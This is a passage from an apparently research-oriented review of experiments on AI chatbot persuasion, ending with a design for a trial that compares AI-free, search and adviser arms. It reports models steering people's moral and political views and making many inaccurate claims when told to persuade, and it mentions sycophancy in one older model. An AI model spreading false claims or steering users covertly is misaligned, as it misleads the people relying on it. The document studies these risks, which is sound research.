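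10^(3.5 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 160 times the compute.

The comparison depends on the two versions being the same size, which only OpenAI can confirm. If they are, an update released under the same product name changed persuasiveness as much as a huge increase in scale did.

The researchers also tried two methods of their own to make models more persuasive. One trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It raised persuasion by 0.26 points, which chance could easily explain. The other used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and participants saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for the open models but only 0.63 on average for the developers' models, possibly because their drafts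 varied less.

In a 2025 preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that the reward model made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters roughly 6 to 9 points more persuasive. This made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, whose initial training used about 50 times the compute. However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so a much larger model was choosing among the small model's drafts. The experiment shows that a small model can draft highly persuasive replies, but not that it could pick them out without help.

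Other work suggests that specialised training can make up for size. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a small model that did better than models like GPT-4 at making tweets more persuasive. Researchers had trained it for this task using explanations of why some tweets persuade better than others.

### What this means for a weaker-model arm

An older or smaller model is therefore not simply a lower dose of the same adviser. Suppose a trial's frontier adviser has 100 times the compute of its weaker one, which would be worth about 3.2 points. Suppose also that the weaker adviser's post-training makes it 3.5 points more persuasive than the frontier adviser's does. The frontier adviser's overall lead would be

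3.2 − 3.5 = −0.3 points.

The two arms would have almost the same results even though greater scale had made models more persuasive. If the frontier adviser had the post-training advantage instead, it would lead by 6.7 points, and more than half of that lead would come from post-training rather than scale.

How much this matters depends on the trial's purpose. Researchers can compare the products as they are if they only want to know whether this year's advisers influence people more than last year's. To predict the effect of even more capable advisers, they need to know what caused the difference, because developers can take post-training in a different direction from one release to the next. Hackenburg and colleagues addressed this by training their open models on the same 100,000 example conversations. This makes the comparison of scale fair, but the models lack the elaborate post-training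 of real frontier advisers.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The most effective of the eight strategies was telling the model to focus on facts and evidence. This moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

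Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of such claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions, and 75 per cent among the developers' models.

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of the model with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. 81 per cent of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Post-training often improved either persuasion or accuracy, but not both.

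| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters told to make up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.5 |

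Telling a model to concentrate on facts also made it less accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate with that instruction and 78 per cent with the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56 and 70 per cent in the second experiment, and 72 and 82 per cent in the third. Newer models were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, released over two years earlier than GPT-4.5, had an inaccuracy rate about 13 percentage points lower.

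The last row of the table suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. Models told to invent information made more false claims but were no more persuasive. Across all conditions, more false claims were also not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims more likely appear because a model producing as many supporting facts as possible runs out of good ones.

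The researchers also estimated what happens when someone combines the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The effect rose to 15.9 points, with an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. In an average condition there were 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. As a rough count, that is

22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 7 false claims instead of 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 1.

Participants in the most persuasive conditions also heard roughly 16 accurate claims instead of 5. They may well have come away believing more true claims and more false ones, so a trial that tested them only on the true ones would make the adviser look better than it was.

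The accuracy figures are less certain than the number of claims might suggest. Two professional fact-checkers agreed well with the automatic ratings (a correlation of 0.84), but they checked only 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o. Nobody did the same check for the newer version or for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's accuracy also differed by 16 points between experiments that used the same kind of instruction, which is another reason not to rely on any single percentage.

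### Frontier models in late 2025

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans. The two issues were a $15-an-hour federal minimum wage and lower in-state college fees for illegal immigrants. They measured the change in the share of people taking the chatbot's side, so their figures can't be compared directly with shifts on a 0-to-100 scale.

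In the first experiment, run in August 2025, chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a real campaign video. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. The difference may therefore reflect time and format as much as the quality of the arguments.

The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models. The table gives each model's effect averaged over both issues and both sides, first overall and then for each of two instructions. The plain instruction only asked the model to persuade, and the information instruction was the successful one from the 2025 study.

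| Model | Overall | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues describe the overall ranking as stable, with Claude first and Grok last, and the first experiment produced much the same order. But the ranking depends on averaging over the instructions. GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four models with the plain instruction and the smallest with the information instruction. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of roughly 2 to 5 points, though GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information instruction in the first experiment (12.7 points instead of 17.1). Giving every adviser the same instructions therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of capability, because those instructions can favour one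 adviser over another.

These results also cast doubt on information density as a general explanation. When Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations, explicit sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association. However, the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only once someone has started to agree.

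Chen and colleagues' two experiments can't establish their conclusion that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, because the experiments differed in design as well as in the models tested. In the August experiment, the chatbots argued one fixed side of each issue to everybody, while in the November experiment they argued against each participant's existing view. Only Grok 4 was tested in both, which allows a rough comparison. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 was 1.0 point less persuasive than Grok 4 in August, and GPT-5 was 3.8 points more persuasive than Grok 4 in November. Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points, and Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 2.9.

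All three changes are in the direction Chen and colleagues suggest. But each has a margin of error of up to about 5 points, and the new models had different post-training as well as greater capability. Nobody seems to have published a cleaner comparison of successive generations that includes models released in 2026.

### Models against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three used ten UK policy positions and six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the results are unlikely to be explained by people knowingly trusting a machine's verdict.

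| Human persuaders | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online participants | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

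The models moved people by about 13 points. The debaters included four world champions, chose the positions they expected to argue best and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No individual persuader's estimated effect was above the models' average.

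The models lost this advantage in one arm, where Hackenburg and colleagues limited their messages to about 50 words and delayed them by about 90 seconds to match the debaters. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits reduced the models' effect by 4.2 points, which left them level with the coached debaters, and cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

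So the same models became much less persuasive without becoming less capable. If a frontier adviser writes longer answers than a weaker one, part of its extra influence may come from length alone. Long answers are part of what people get from such an adviser, so this influence isn't necessarily an artefact, but it is different from influence that comes from better arguments or a better understanding of the user.

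Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Across 13 conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A panel with a more persuasive adviser could therefore end up better or worse informed, and its members would probably not know which.

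When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A difference between arms on the day of a trial may therefore be several times larger than the difference that lasts.

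### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment of the 2026 study, people were asked to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

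*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested frontier models on 14,779 UK adults, who could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses or donate to the organisations behind them. The models had sizeable effects on what people did. Hackenburg and colleagues, citing this work, report that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at prompting action. The model that most changes a panel's stated opinions may therefore not be the one that most changes its members' votes.

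### Persuasion on instruction

In all of these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade. An adviser in ordinary use has no such instruction, and its influence may be very different. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, advice from ChatGPT had no measurable effect on how much people gave to charity, whereas Claude, when told to raise money, had a large effect. The models, charities and sums also differed, so the instruction may not be the only reason for the gap. DeliberationBench found no reliable differences between six models that nobody had told to persuade. Chen and colleagues told four of the same models to persuade and found clearer differences, although they also had far more participants per issue.

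A stronger model could even be more persuasive when told to persuade but influence people less in ordinary use. Suppose a weaker model can move people 8 points when told to persuade them, and a quarter of that, or 2 points, in ordinary conversation. A frontier model might be able to move them 12 points when told to persuade but, because it presents both sides more fairly, only a tenth of that, or 1.2 points, in ordinary conversation. Its persuasive ability would be 50 per cent greater than the weaker model's, while its ordinary influence would be 40 per cent smaller.

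## Advisers given a known moral or political lean

A trial may find that people who consulted an ordinary adviser reached much the same conclusions as people who had none. The adviser may have steered nobody, or the questions may have been too crude, the conversations too short or the groups too small to reveal the steering. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by adding known-lean arms, in which advisers argue in a direction the researchers have chosen.

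Suppose 48 per cent of the AI-free panel support advance requests for assisted death, as do 49 per cent of the panel with an ordinary adviser. Two further panels have advisers instructed to argue for and against such requests. If support in those panels ends at 76 and 40 per cent respectively, the trial can clearly detect steering, and the one-point difference is fair evidence that the ordinary adviser did little steering. If support ends at 49 and 47 per cent, the one-point difference is almost no evidence about the ordinary adviser, because even deliberate advocacy had no clear effect. This check, which laboratories call a positive control, covers only the kind of steering the researchers put in, so a measure that detects open advocacy could still miss a slight slant in an adviser's choice of facts.

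In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer or the other. In a later survey, these participants' opinions shifted towards the answer their assistant favoured.

### Deontological and utilitarian advisers

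In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two advisers on GPT-4o, one leaning towards deontology and the other towards utilitarianism, instead of giving them a side on one issue. Deontologists judge an action by whether it follows moral rules, even when breaking a rule would do more good. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. If a self-driving car can't avoid a crash, a utilitarian would choose whatever kills the fewest people, while a deontologist might refuse to sacrifice a pedestrian deliberately.

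They measured participants' moral inclinations with 20 dilemmas, each of which asks whether a harmful action is appropriate. In ten of them the harm does more good than it costs, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it does too little good, and both theories reject it. Counting how often someone accepts harm in the conflicting cases is not enough, because she may care a great deal about outcomes or simply not mind harm very much. A method called process dissociation separates the two. It assumes that a person answers by outcomes with probability *U* and otherwise rejects harm on principle with probability *D*. This gives

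*U* = share of harms rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they conflict

*D* = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − *U*).

Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms when the theories agree and four of the ten when they conflict has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a *D* of 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. *D* can't be calculated when *U* is 1, so the researchers had to exclude the few people whose answers were entirely utilitarian.

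In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with a randomly assigned adviser and judged it again. Two weeks after that they judged all 20 once more without help. The discussions were short, at about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. The scores in the table appear to be standardised, so one unit would be roughly one standard deviation.

| Adviser | Inclination measured | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
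|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The deontological and utilitarian advisers each strengthened the inclination they favoured by more than 0.8 and did not significantly change the other. After two weeks, 72 per cent of the deontological shift and 81 per cent of the utilitarian shift remained. The study had no group without AI, but practice can't explain why two randomly assigned groups moved in different directions.

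Lyu and colleagues found a significant decline only for the deontological shift, and concluded that some moral principles last longer than others. But the two declines were 0.23 and 0.16, a difference chance could easily produce. They also took the lasting effects as a sign that people had internalised the arguments, but some participants may instead have remembered their answers, because the final test repeated dilemmas they had already discussed. People can also hold a view for weeks after adopting it on trust.

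The second study recruited 300 Americans and added an arm without AI. The researchers excluded 22 participants who failed an attention check and four whose answers were wholly utilitarian, leaving 274 for analysis.

| Arm | Deontological inclination | Utilitarian inclination |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological adviser | 0.45 | −0.59 |
| No adviser | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Utilitarian adviser | −0.28 | 0.62 |

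Compared with no adviser, the deontological adviser raised deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered utilitarian inclination by 0.75. The utilitarian adviser raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 and made no clear difference to deontological inclination. The measure can evidently detect moral steering with effects this large.

### Effects on policy views

Participants in the second study then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it, both on seven-point scales. The advisers had discussed the dilemmas but not the policies.

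Lyu and colleagues estimated how far each adviser changed policy views by way of moral inclinations:

indirect effect = adviser's effect on the inclination × the inclination's association with support for the policy.

For the deontological adviser, this effect through deontological inclination was negative for every policy. It was statistically significant for voting intentions on all 11 policies and for agreement with ten. The reductions in agreement ranged from 0.20 points for the death penalty, which was not significant, to 0.52 for abortion rights. Agreement with legalising assisted dying for competent adults fell by 0.22 points (interval 0.01 to 0.49). An adviser could therefore influence a panel's view of assisted dying without mentioning it.

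The utilitarian adviser had no significant indirect effect on any policy. The researchers had expected this, since people who care about consequences can disagree about what a policy will lead to. But the researchers expected deontological thinking to make people wary of endorsing any change that might break a moral rule.

The evidence for these effects on policy is weaker than the evidence for the shifts in inclination. Random assignment supports only the first part of the multiplication. The second part is a correlation, and religious belief, for example, could make a person both more deontological and more opposed to legal abortion. The article's main tables also omit average support for each policy in each arm, which would be the simplest comparison.

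Another possible explanation is that some participants just got used to refusing. In all 20 dilemmas, the deontological answer is to reject the harm, so an adviser that followed its instructions would have argued for "no" 20 times in a row. Participants then had to say yes or no to 11 new policy proposals. Researchers could test this explanation by wording half of the proposals so that a deontologist would be expected to approve.

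### Natural and steered conversations

Nobody programs an ordinary adviser to defend one moral theory, so these experiments don't settle how much influence an ordinary adviser has. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They first asked 43 models to vote on bills, court cases and survey questions. A single model could be strongly liberal on one issue and conservative on another, so they measured lean topic by topic and chose models from the liberal and conservative ends for each topic.

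Their confirmatory sample consisted of 1,523 Americans, who each considered a proposal on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned the participant to one of six conditions:

- a conservative-leaning model told only to stay on topic and behave naturally
- a liberal-leaning model with the same instruction
- a conservative-leaning model told to argue the conservative side
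- a liberal-leaning model told to argue the liberal side
- a model told to present both sides
- no conversation.

Each conversation lasted three minutes, and participants then supported or opposed the proposal. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means participants moved towards the model's side. The last row compares the steered conversations with the natural ones.

| Comparison | Effect (percentage points) | Odds ratio (95 per cent interval) |
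|---|---|---|
| All leaning models together | +3.5 | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) |
| Natural conversations | −0.2 | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) |
| Steered minus natural | +10.6 | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) |

The pooled effect of 3.5 points describes neither kind of conversation. If natural conversations moved people by −0.2 points and steered ones by about 10.4, an average of 3.5 implies that steered conversations made up roughly a third of the mix:

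−0.2 + 0.35 × 10.6 ≈ 3.5.

With an even split, the same models would have produced a pooled effect of about 5 points. Aldahoul and colleagues compare their 3.5 points with campaign advertisements, which moved votes by at most 2.3 points in the studies they cite. That comparison doesn't apply to advisers in ordinary use, because the whole effect comes from steering.

The result for natural conversations rules out a large influence but not a small one. For someone equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, the top of the interval (an odds ratio of 1.17) corresponds to a gap of about 4 percentage points in the chance of support between talking to a conservative-leaning and a liberal-leaning model. The smallest effect the researchers had set in advance as meaningful corresponds to about 11 points, but an influence well below that could still decide a close vote. Participants also gave only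 one yes-or-no answer per proposal, so the experiment could not detect people becoming less sure without changing sides.

The models may have had little natural influence because their lean hardly showed. Half of the natural conversations ended on the model's measured side, compared with 60 per cent of the steered ones. The researchers also took political questions from 1,019 real ChatGPT conversations, put them to five other models and had three more models judge the replies. On the 883 questions that all three judges validly rated, at least two judges classed 64 to 80 per cent of each model's replies as neutral, although the judges often disagreed. People might therefore respond quite differently to an adviser that expressed the same lean more openly.

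Most of the 43 models leaned liberal on the survey questions, so a comparison between two natural models could have missed an influence they shared. That is unlikely here because people who talked to either kind of natural model gave much the same answers as people who talked to the balanced model or to no model.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, did find natural influence. Registered American voters discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three models over five exchanges. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three consistently favoured Biden in the conversations, and his lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Natural influence may therefore depend on the topic and on how obvious a model's lean is. The two experiments may also disagree partly because participants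 in *Hidden Persuaders* divided 100 per cent between the candidates, which captures smaller changes than a yes-or-no answer.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

When an adviser with a known lean changes people's views, researchers still have to find out whether its reasons caused the change. Landes and colleagues varied the reasons in an experiment with 663 people. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants gave a first answer on a 100-point scale. Later, a chatbot recommended the selfish option with sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the risk of a laptop becoming sentient and feeling undervalued.

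The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. The absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way, a backfire that Landes and colleagues had not predicted and treat with caution. Sensible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than the bare recommendation. The researchers interpret this as deference.

From the published averages, sensible reasons appear to have moved people about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation did. By a rough calculation, the true benefit of the reasons could be anywhere from zero to about 7 points, so they may have contributed something. The stronger evidence for deference is that people changed their answers at all when the recommendation came with no supporting argument.

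Asking participants what influenced them would not settle the matter. People who had read sensible reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers had not moved significantly further. Most participants also thought the chatbot had not affected their answer.

A trial therefore has to vary the reasons themselves. A plausible argument with a flaw that an attentive person could find would be a better test than an absurd one, which would expose only people who are barely reading. For example, an adviser might defend advance requests by citing a safeguard that, according to the panel's own briefing, doesn't cover patients with dementia. People who weigh reasons should change their views less than they would after a sound argument, while people who defer to the adviser should change theirs just as much.

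### What opposed leans measure

Arms with opposed leans measure people's susceptibility to an adviser, not whether ordinary advisers have a lean. In the invented trial, the panels with advisers for and against advance requests ended at 76 and 40 per cent, and the AI-free panel at 48. Half the gap between the opposed panels is the average pull of an adviser towards its own side:

(76 − 40) ÷ 2 = 18 percentage points.

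The midpoint of the two panels shows what the advisers did in common:

(76 + 40) ÷ 2 − 48 = 10 percentage points.

Both advisers may have mentioned facts that support advance requests but were missing from the briefing. Or the underlying model may be biased towards such requests, and some of that bias may have come through even in its arguments against them.

Suppose the panel with an ordinary adviser had ended at 68 per cent instead of 49. That would be 10 points above the midpoint of 58, towards the panel whose adviser argued in favour. A perfectly balanced adviser with better information could produce the same result, so the figure would not show whether the ordinary adviser has a lean, or how large it is. To find out whether it has one, researchers have to examine what it writes or compare its influence with an independent standard such as a deliberative poll.

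*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows why experiments comparing advisers with opposite leanings also need a group without AI. In its experiment, 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed obscure political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. On topics that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing, the neutral version moved both parties in a liberal direction. The liberal version moved them no further, so it seemed to have no effect when compared only with the neutral one. Because every participant talked to a model, the experiment didn't measure how far people would have moved without one.

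Some experiments have the adviser argue against whatever each participant believes. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30 per cent of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading a model's counterarguments. This also measures susceptibility and has the same limit, since ordinary advisers don't contradict everyone. No group received counterarguments from a person, so the reversals may have had little to do with AI.

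Users' susceptibility to an adviser's lean matters even if today's advisers are balanced, because developers can change a model's lean. Aldahoul and colleagues found that three model families' answers to survey questions were mostly near the political centre before post-training and close to those of strong Democrats afterwards. The known-lean arms give some idea of what would happen to users' views if a developer gave a widely used adviser a new lean, on purpose or by accident.

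### The ethics of steering participants

In known-lean arms, researchers deliberately steer participants, which the trial is supposed to guard against, and participants usually don't know it is happening. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, steered conversations looked like ordinary informational chats, and the university's review board exempted the study from full review. Landes and colleagues recruited only people who had already agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Lyu and colleagues obtained ethical approval and informed consent, but they don't mention debriefing in their methods section, even though participants' moral inclinations were still different two weeks later.

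After the study, Fisher and colleagues debriefed participants by telling them that the model might have been biased. They also offered everyone the chance to withdraw, but nobody did. Debriefing respects people's right to know how researchers have treated them. However, withdrawing only removes a participant's data and doesn't undo the change in her views.

Knowing about the bias may not reverse that change either. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which warnings before or after the writing task did not reduce the assistant's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that warnings may work better when the supposed bias favours the opposing party, but a researcher can't count on that to undo the effects of a moral conversation.

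A debriefing should therefore do more than disclose the instruction. Researchers could show participants what the adviser left out, give them the best case for the other side and contact them again some weeks later to see whether the shift has faded. Nobody seems to have tested whether this restores people's earlier views. Researchers can also make consent more specific by telling everyone at the start that some advisers will take a side and that they will learn at the end whether theirs did. This warning would probably make participants more guarded than ordinary users, so the trial would underestimate how easily ordinary users are swayed.

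Assigning equal numbers of participants to the two sides keeps the average opinion roughly where it was, which matters if a real vote is coming up, but it doesn't protect any individual. Researchers can keep these arms small so that fewer people are affected. The sample needed to detect an effect shrinks with the square of the effect's size, so an effect five times as large takes about one twenty-fifth as many people. Researchers can also screen out anyone for whom the question is pressing, such as someone whose mother has just been diagnosed with dementia.

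Answers after the debriefing are also useful data. If a participant drops her new view once she learns that the adviser was instructed to take a side, the adviser probably steered her. If she keeps the view and can defend it, the adviser may have given her a good reason despite those instructions.

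## Designing a trial with four levels of assistance

Suppose researchers want to know how AI advisers affect people's views about future generations. They ask participants to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that governments should give the wellbeing of people born 100 years from now as much weight as that of people alive today.

This is a moral question with factual parts. Governments often discount future benefits, which means counting them for less the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, £100 of benefit in 100 years counts today for only

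100 ÷ 1.03¹⁰⁰ ≈ £5.

Someone might accept that rate because she expects future people to be richer, which is a forecast, or because she thinks later lives matter less, which is a moral view. An adviser could explain the difference to her. It could also steer her by presenting the moral view as if it were standard economics.

The session would last about 90 minutes:

1. Participants rate the statement, give their reasons and answer some factual questions (10 minutes).
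2. Researchers form groups of eight and randomly assign each whole group to an arm. Everyone reads the same briefing (15 minutes).
3. Participants work alone with whatever their arm allows (25 minutes).
4. Researchers remove the tools, and participants answer again (10 minutes).
5. Each group discusses the question, and its members give a final rating (30 minutes).

### What each arm can use

| Arm | What participants can use |
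|---|---|
| AI-free | The briefing, a notepad and their own knowledge |
| Search-only | The same, plus web search without AI summaries |
| Smaller adviser | The same as search-only, plus a small current model from developer A |
| Older adviser | The same as search-only, plus developer A's leading model of a year or two ago |
| Frontier adviser A | The same as search-only, plus developer A's best available model |
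| Frontier advisers B and C (two arms) | The same as search-only, plus the best available model from another developer |

Keeping AI out of the AI-free arm is difficult because researchers have to block not only chatbots but also search engines, voice assistants, writing tools and the AI features in web browsers. The safest way is to run the session in person, on laptops the researchers provide, with phones put away. Online, they have to rely partly on participants' honesty. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ended their online survey for anyone who admitted to being an AI agent and excluded anyone who solved an optional programming task in under seven seconds. Such checks can catch software that answers in a participant's place, but they can't detect a participant who consults a chatbot on her phone.

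If one in five people in the AI-free arm used a chatbot anyway, and a chatbot moves people by 8 points, the measured difference would shrink to 6.4 points. Detecting it would take (8 ÷ 6.4)² ≈ 1.6 times as many people.

For the search-only arm, researchers could build a plain search page that sends each query to a search engine and displays only titles, links and short extracts. The page should leave out AI summaries, since these can change attitudes by themselves, and block chatbot sites. Researchers can check the browsing records for anything that got through. Some pages people open will still contain AI-written text, which no filter can reliably remove.

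People in the adviser arms get the same search page, so each level adds to the one before. The advisers themselves should either all search the web through that page or not search at all. If only the frontier adviser could look things up, the trial would compare access to sources as well as capability.

Researchers may not be able to use the most capable models. According to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), Google first opened Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology. In June, American export controls also forced Anthropic to suspend access to two earlier models for almost three weeks, which would have left any trial arm using them without a model. "Frontier" therefore has to mean the best model that researchers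 can reliably get, and they should name a substitute in advance.

### What researchers can't fully match

All advisers can share one chat window, one set of instructions and one time limit, but some differences will remain. A model that reasons at length before replying leaves less time for conversation, so 25 minutes may allow 12 exchanges with one adviser and 7 with another. Researchers can delay the faster adviser's replies, though that makes it less like the product people use. They can also cap message length, but Hackenburg and colleagues made models much less persuasive by shortening and delaying their messages, so a cap would remove part of what the trial is meant to measure. It is probably best to record message length in the main arms without limiting it.

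Identical instructions can also suit one model better than another, as they did in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Researchers cannot always control settings such as temperature, which determines how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that developers can no longer change the temperature on Claude 4.7 and later models. Researchers can leave every adviser on its default setting, but the default may produce more varied answers in one model than in another.

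The models' training data will also end at different dates, so some models will have less information about recent events. This matters less for a question about future generations than for one about current policy, and a good briefing can cover recent facts.

### Choosing the weaker models

Researchers can make an adviser weaker in at least four ways, and each changes something else too.

| How the weaker adviser differs | Advantage | What else changes |
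|---|---|---|
| Age | It is a product people really used | Post-training, manner, and how recent its knowledge is |
| Size | It comes from the same developer and period | Speed, and possibly post-training |
| Reasoning time | It is the same model with the same knowledge | Delay and length of replies; the gap in capability may be small |
| Restricted tools | It is the same model with the same manner | Access to sources, more than the ability to reason |

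Model age is the most natural way to set the levels of assistance, but also the most confounded. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes that model, released in March 2024, as sensitive, playful and "prone to philosophical monologues". VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT 4o model* reports a critic's view that GPT-4o was especially prone to sycophancy. If people reached different conclusions with either of these models than with a newer one, the cause might be the older model's manner, especially on a moral question.

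Limiting reasoning time changes the least, because the model stays the same, but the result may be uninformative. DiGiuseppe and Robison read earlier persuasion research as showing that reasoning models have only a small advantage, so two settings of one model might influence people almost equally. Removing web search breaks the rule about equal access to sources, so it belongs in a separate experiment.

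Including both a smaller model and an older one is useful because they have different confounds. The smaller model differs from the frontier adviser in speed and the older one differs in manner, so if both shift people's views less than the frontier adviser does, neither confound is likely to be the whole explanation. However, the smaller model may have been trained partly on the frontier model's output and could have picked up its leanings.

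Researchers should also check before the trial that the weaker models are weaker at this task. They could ask each adviser the factual questions on discounting and have it look for planted errors in arguments about future generations. They should exclude any model that can't stay on the subject.

### Older models disappear

Hosted models run on the developer's computers, so the developer can switch them off. The table shows the status of some of the models used in the experiments described so far. The dates come from OpenAI's retirement schedule, Anthropic's list and, for Google, TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).

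| Model | Used by | End of normal access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hewitt and colleagues | 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chen and colleagues | 30 November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hewitt and colleagues | 1 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Hewitt and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Hackenburg and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | DiGiuseppe and Robison; Chen and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |

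By the end of 2026, three of the six models in DeliberationBench will no longer be available from their developers in the usual way. Other companies that host Claude models set their own dates. Google's method poses the greatest risk to a trial. After 1 December, requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash will go to a newer model instead of failing, so researchers who missed the announcement could finish the trial with two different models in one arm.

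AI companies give little notice before retiring a model compared with the time it takes to plan, approve and run a large trial. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, but it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after it shuts a model down.

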